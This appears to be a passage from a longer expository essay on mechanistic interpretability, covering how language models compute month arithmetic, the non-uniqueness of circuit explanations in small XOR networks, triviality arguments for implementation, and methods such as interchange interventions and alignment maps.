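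Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They say that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. They contrast this with a general algorithm, but whether the heuristics together form one again depends on the level of description. Adding up the scores from many rough conditions and choosing the highest-scoring answer is also a procedure, and it resembles the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

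### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one.

The evidence comes from interchange interventions. Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues found that up to layer 18 they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately with over 95% success. Just after that layer's neurons, success with the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result instead. When they then copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they copied it from the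 question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14.

The second experiment is more revealing because it shows that the model distinguishes 9 from 21, whereas a model that worked on a twelve-month circle would treat them as the same, since both lead to September. The model often computes the right sum even when it names the wrong month. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into an ordinary sum produced the correct total (30 in this case) in 63% of trials.

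The model represents the sum itself on circles too, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 12. The circle with period 2 shows whether the sum is even, and the one with period 5 gives its remainder after division by 5. For example, 14 is even and has remainder 4, so its last digit must be 4. This is an exact case of the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 is 2 × 5. The periods also help explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 after the swap. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds for months.

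Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, account for most of the layer's contribution to the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron's output is a product of two quantities, which gives the model a direct way to multiply that the layers after attention in the small networks lacked. On questions about months, weekdays or hours, one quantity depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The study covers a single model and doesn't explain how that model gets from 14 to February.

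Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence*, found less sharing in Qwen2.5-7B, another open model. They searched separately for small groups of neurons sufficient for each of seven tasks, including ones about months, weekdays and letters of the alphabet. Of the neurons in either of two groups, typically about 12% were in both. This low overlap may partly reflect the search, since several different small groups could each be sufficient for the same task.

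Yet the groups could partly replace one another. Desai and Pendharkar disabled one task's group while the model worked on a second task, then filled those neurons with the activations they have when the model does the first task. This restored much more of the lost performance when both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction, such as one weekday forward and one month forward, than when the steps differed. The gap between the two cases was about 65% of the lost performance. The circuits are mostly separate if judged by which neurons they use, but they have a good deal in common if judged by whether the rest of the network can use one circuit's results in place of another's, which is closer to observational equivalence.

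## Can experiments single out one algorithm inside a network?

To show that a network runs an algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Philosophers have long worried that such mappings are too easy to find. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Putnam's version, which concerns finite automata (machines with a finite set of states) that have no input or output. Putnam held that any ordinary object exposed to its surroundings goes through the states of any such automaton, for any number of steps.

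The argument depends on how one defines the states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, no two exactly alike. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. In the automaton, A would lead to B however the machine had got into A. The definition for the rock covers only four states that actually occurred, not what the rock would have done if someone had heated it first. But according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam also argued that anyone free to define the states can match the what-if behavior too. Chalmers's account therefore splits each state of the computation into components and requires the system to realize every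 component.

An interchange intervention is a test of this kind because it puts part of a network into the state that part would have had on another input. Can more than one algorithm pass the test?

### Counting every explanation

Several algorithms can pass for the same network, because swapping two numbers together has the same effect as swapping their sum, even if the network hasn't added them. Suppose one layer holds a, b and c in three separate activations, and the next layer adds all three. Then (a + b) + c, (a + c) + b and a + (b + c) all pass every test of their intermediate sum, although the network never computes a + b, a + c or b + c.

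In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations. Their main example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation specifies which logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and which neurons hold each gate's result.

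They first worked from the network up, testing each sub-network with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed all the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, and found 536 on average.

One neuron can have several readings because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Here is a made-up network with two hidden neurons:

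| Inputs | First neuron: a + b | Second neuron: max(0, 2a + 2b − 1) | Output: 3 × first − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If only an activation of 0 counts as a logical 0, the first neuron computes "or". If activations of 0 and 1 both count as a logical 0, it computes "and". The second neuron has the same two readings. XOR is "or, and not both", so we can take the first neuron as "or" and the second as "and", or the other way round. Both explanations fit all four inputs.

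We can distinguish these two readings with an intervention that runs the network on (0, 1) but sets the first neuron to its value from (0, 0). If that neuron computes "and", its value is 0 for both inputs, so the output should still be 1. The output is instead −2, which is below any sensible cutoff and so counts as 0, as the "or" reading predicts.

Interventions didn't remove the ambiguity in the trained network, however. Working from the algorithm down, Méloux and colleagues picked two ways of building XOR from gates and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test. Both algorithms passed, in 159 placements altogether. So they found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

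| What is not unique | Finding for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| The reading of a given circuit | 536 on average |
| The algorithm that passes intervention tests | both candidates pass |
| The place of a given algorithm | several perfect placements for each |

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209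 valid circuits.

These counts treat the same algorithm in two different locations as two explanations. At this depth, only 56 formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" compute XOR, so many of the roughly 45,000 circuit readings probably share an algorithm and differ in where they place it. Uncertainty about location matters less to someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR than to someone who wants to edit it. But the fact that two different algorithms both passed is a problem for both people.

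Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behavior or helps people control it. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A third is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They also suggest judging explanations by many criteria together. Finally, they allow that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

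### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they have found the same kind of ambiguity there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models (a family of open language models) with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that a behavior generally has several circuits with little overlap. This happens because different sets of connections can have similar total effects. Suppose four connections add 6, 1, 4 and 3 to the score of the right answer. The first two add 7 in total and so do the last two, so either pair can stand in for all four. The totals don't have to match exactly, as long as the right answer still scores highest. A large model has so many combinations of connections that near-matches are unavoidable.

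This suggests that a model whose top answer only narrowly beats the next one should have fewer interchangeable circuits, since small mismatches would then change its choice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the opposite for small groups of neurons. It tested every subset of the groups that a researcher would normally report, and alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The results don't contradict each other, because the proof concerns connections across a whole model and the paper tested subsets of one selected group. But the proof is a poor guide to where the ambiguity will be worst.

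The unit of description also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are largely the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also vary between examples of the same task.

### Any network, any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the alignment map to be any reversible re-encoding of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

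| Assumption | Why they think it reasonable |
|---|---|
| One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3, … | True of texts and digital images |
| No two inputs give a layer the same activations | Almost certain for transformers with random initial weights |
| At every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it | Appears to hold in practice for language models |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Modern networks are large |
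| The network performs the task correctly | Few people would look for the algorithm otherwise |

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a network adds three numbers and we hypothesize that some layer represents s = a + b. By the second assumption, the layer's activations identify the input, so the map can re-encode them as a list of new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input by itself. (One real number can do this, since there are more real numbers than inputs.) We let one coordinate stand for s. On the input (4, 5, 6), that coordinate contains a code for "4, 5, 6", which a lookup table translates into s = 9.

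Suppose we now swap that coordinate into a run on (1, 2, 3). The new list has one coordinate that encodes (4, 5, 6), while the others encode (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces such a mixed list, so we can still choose how the map decodes it. The algorithm requires the output 9 + 3 = 12, so we decode the list into activations from which the later layers produce 12. Such activations exist by the third assumption. There are infinitely many of them, so we can give each mixed list its own, which keeps the map reversible.

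The map does the addition, and the argument doesn't depend on how the network adds. The same method works for any procedure that computes the right function. With unrestricted maps and enough neurons, "this network implements this algorithm" therefore means only "this network computes this function". Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard describe the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because it holds even when an implementation must have the correct what-if behavior.

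A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to decide whether the objects in each of two pairs are the same, and then whether those two answers agree. With linear maps, the expected algorithm fitted the early layers of a small network well and the third layer much worse, which seems to show where the network computes what. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on a network with random weights.

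They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two larger of four Pythia models learned the task, but the algorithm fitted all four perfectly before they were trained. An untrained model can't complete these sentences, so the map must have learned to do it.

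For one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small. Some algorithms are much harder to fit than others, even though the theorem guarantees that a map exists.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Geiger, Harding and Icard justify this by arguing that if a linear map can extract a piece of information, later parts of the system can probably use it easily. But networks don't always store information in a form that a linear map can extract. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols distinguish the symbols' positions by scale, like the layers of an onion, and no linear map can separate those positions.

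Linear maps can also fit variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a model that chooses "is" or "are" to suit the subject of a sentence. Let v be an activation that controls the choice, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Add an activation g that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and that no later layer reads. For example:

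| | g | v | g + v | g − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Source: "the woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Base after swapping g + v | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The coordinates g + v and g − v are the original two rotated by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. Swapping one of these new coordinates makes v positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are". Although g has no effect at all in an ordinary run, the swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, because it connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that affects the output.

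The same thing happened with a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it represents whether to carry a 1. Swapping this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, but when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions it found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this doesn't prove that the model wasn't using those dimensions. A second sign that it wasn't is that the direction separating sums with and without a carry is at right angles to the one that changes the answer, whereas for genuine subject-verb agreement the two directions can line up.

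Another remedy is to penalize complicated maps. As the largest Pythia model in the earlier experiment learned its task, simpler maps became sufficient, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy. This fits the idea that a simple map finds something the network has learned. But nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how complex a probe may be, and Sutter and colleagues point out that they never settled it.

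The best reply so far is to test whether a map generalizes. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map built from a lookup table should fail like this because it has no entries for the new names. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some map exists, but say that most claims of this kind explain very little. On their account, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, if a child uses a general procedure to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows after learning to tell up from down.

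However, the new inputs have to differ enough from the training examples. The non-linear maps did well on new examples made in the same way, and so did the map used to find a carry variable in Llama. A researcher must therefore decide which changes an explanation should hold under, and that depends on the explanation's purpose.

### Interventions as a stronger observer

An interchange intervention changes a network's internal state, but its score depends only on outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy uses only one fact about the algorithm, its output after the swap, and ignores its variables and the rules that connect them. Their method therefore doesn't use an algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher lists the possible answers and specifies that a swap should transfer the position of the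 chosen option from the source to the base. The model's own probabilities provide everything else. On a standard benchmark, this method located variables about as well as one that runs a full algorithm to get its training labels, when both had the same data and training budget.

The test is therefore extensional. It compares two functions that each take a base input and a source input and return an output. They have more inputs than the original function, so they can differ even where the original outputs agree. Similarly, adding errors and early exits to PCF made left-first and right-first addition different functions. Interventions turn part of a network's intension into extension for an observer who can overwrite activations.

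The comparison breaks down over who chooses the experiments. Observational equivalence requires agreement in *every* surrounding program, and the language determines what those programs can do. Causal abstraction instead compares a swap in the network with a swap in the algorithm, and a map chosen by the researcher determines which swaps correspond. If N(b, s; φ) is the network's output after a swap through the map φ, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's, the condition is

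$$\text{for some } \varphi,\ \text{for all } b \text{ and } s:\quad N(b,s;\varphi)=A(b,s).$$

Because the condition only has to hold "for some φ", the researcher can choose a φ that makes the experiments fit the hypothesis. If φ can be anything, the condition rules out no algorithm that computes the right function, however many pairs the researcher tests. In programming languages, a stronger observer always makes at least as many distinctions as a weaker one, whereas here a researcher with more freedom in choosing φ makes fewer.

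Another difference is that researchers know every weight of the network, whereas a surrounding program has no access to the inside of the part it calls. An experimenter who could set each activation to any value would eventually learn how every neuron depends on the ones before it, but the weights already contain this information. More experiments on the same network can refute a particular map but can't determine which maps are acceptable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this agreement showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Locating them requires an alignment that assigns each variable its own separate part.

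### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either one works. They call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations, so any network that fits one also fits the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so they take samples. They change parts of a network that don't contribute to the behavior, which gives variants that should share its interpretation. Then they check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of a variant than to those of the other network, where "similar" means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. They repeat this n times in both directions and count the number k of cases in which the variant is at least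 as similar. The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{k}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the two networks work the same way, the variant should win about half of the 2n comparisons, so k is about n and the score is near 1. If the variant always wins, k is 2n and the score is 0.

To test the method on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10 or the reverse. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include them all. Sun and Toneva turned each procedure into a transformer with the RASP language and generated 100 variants of it, with different designs and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

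Networks with the same procedure got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups. The method therefore separated two approaches with nearly the same outputs, using only activations. It also placed the sorting procedures between "same" and "different", as many programmers might.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had found one circuit across the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores fit that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess at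 the reason. To use the method on these models, researchers also need to know which parts belong to the circuit, so some of the uncertainty about circuits carries over to its results.

The definition works only at a fixed level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" for this reason, and argue that a notion of algorithm independent of any level gives absurd results. At one extreme, the interpretation is the network's complete computation and only one alignment is allowed. The interpretation then has just one implementation, and two networks are equivalent only if their weights are identical. At the other extreme, the interpretation has a single variable, the output, so every network that computes the function implements it and all these networks are equivalent. Unrestricted alignment maps give the same result even when the interpretation has more variables.

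Between the extremes, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two interpretations' sets of implementations and call the interpretations approximately equivalent if that distance is below some limit. Approximate equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because small distances can add up, as in the chain from merge sort to insertion sort.
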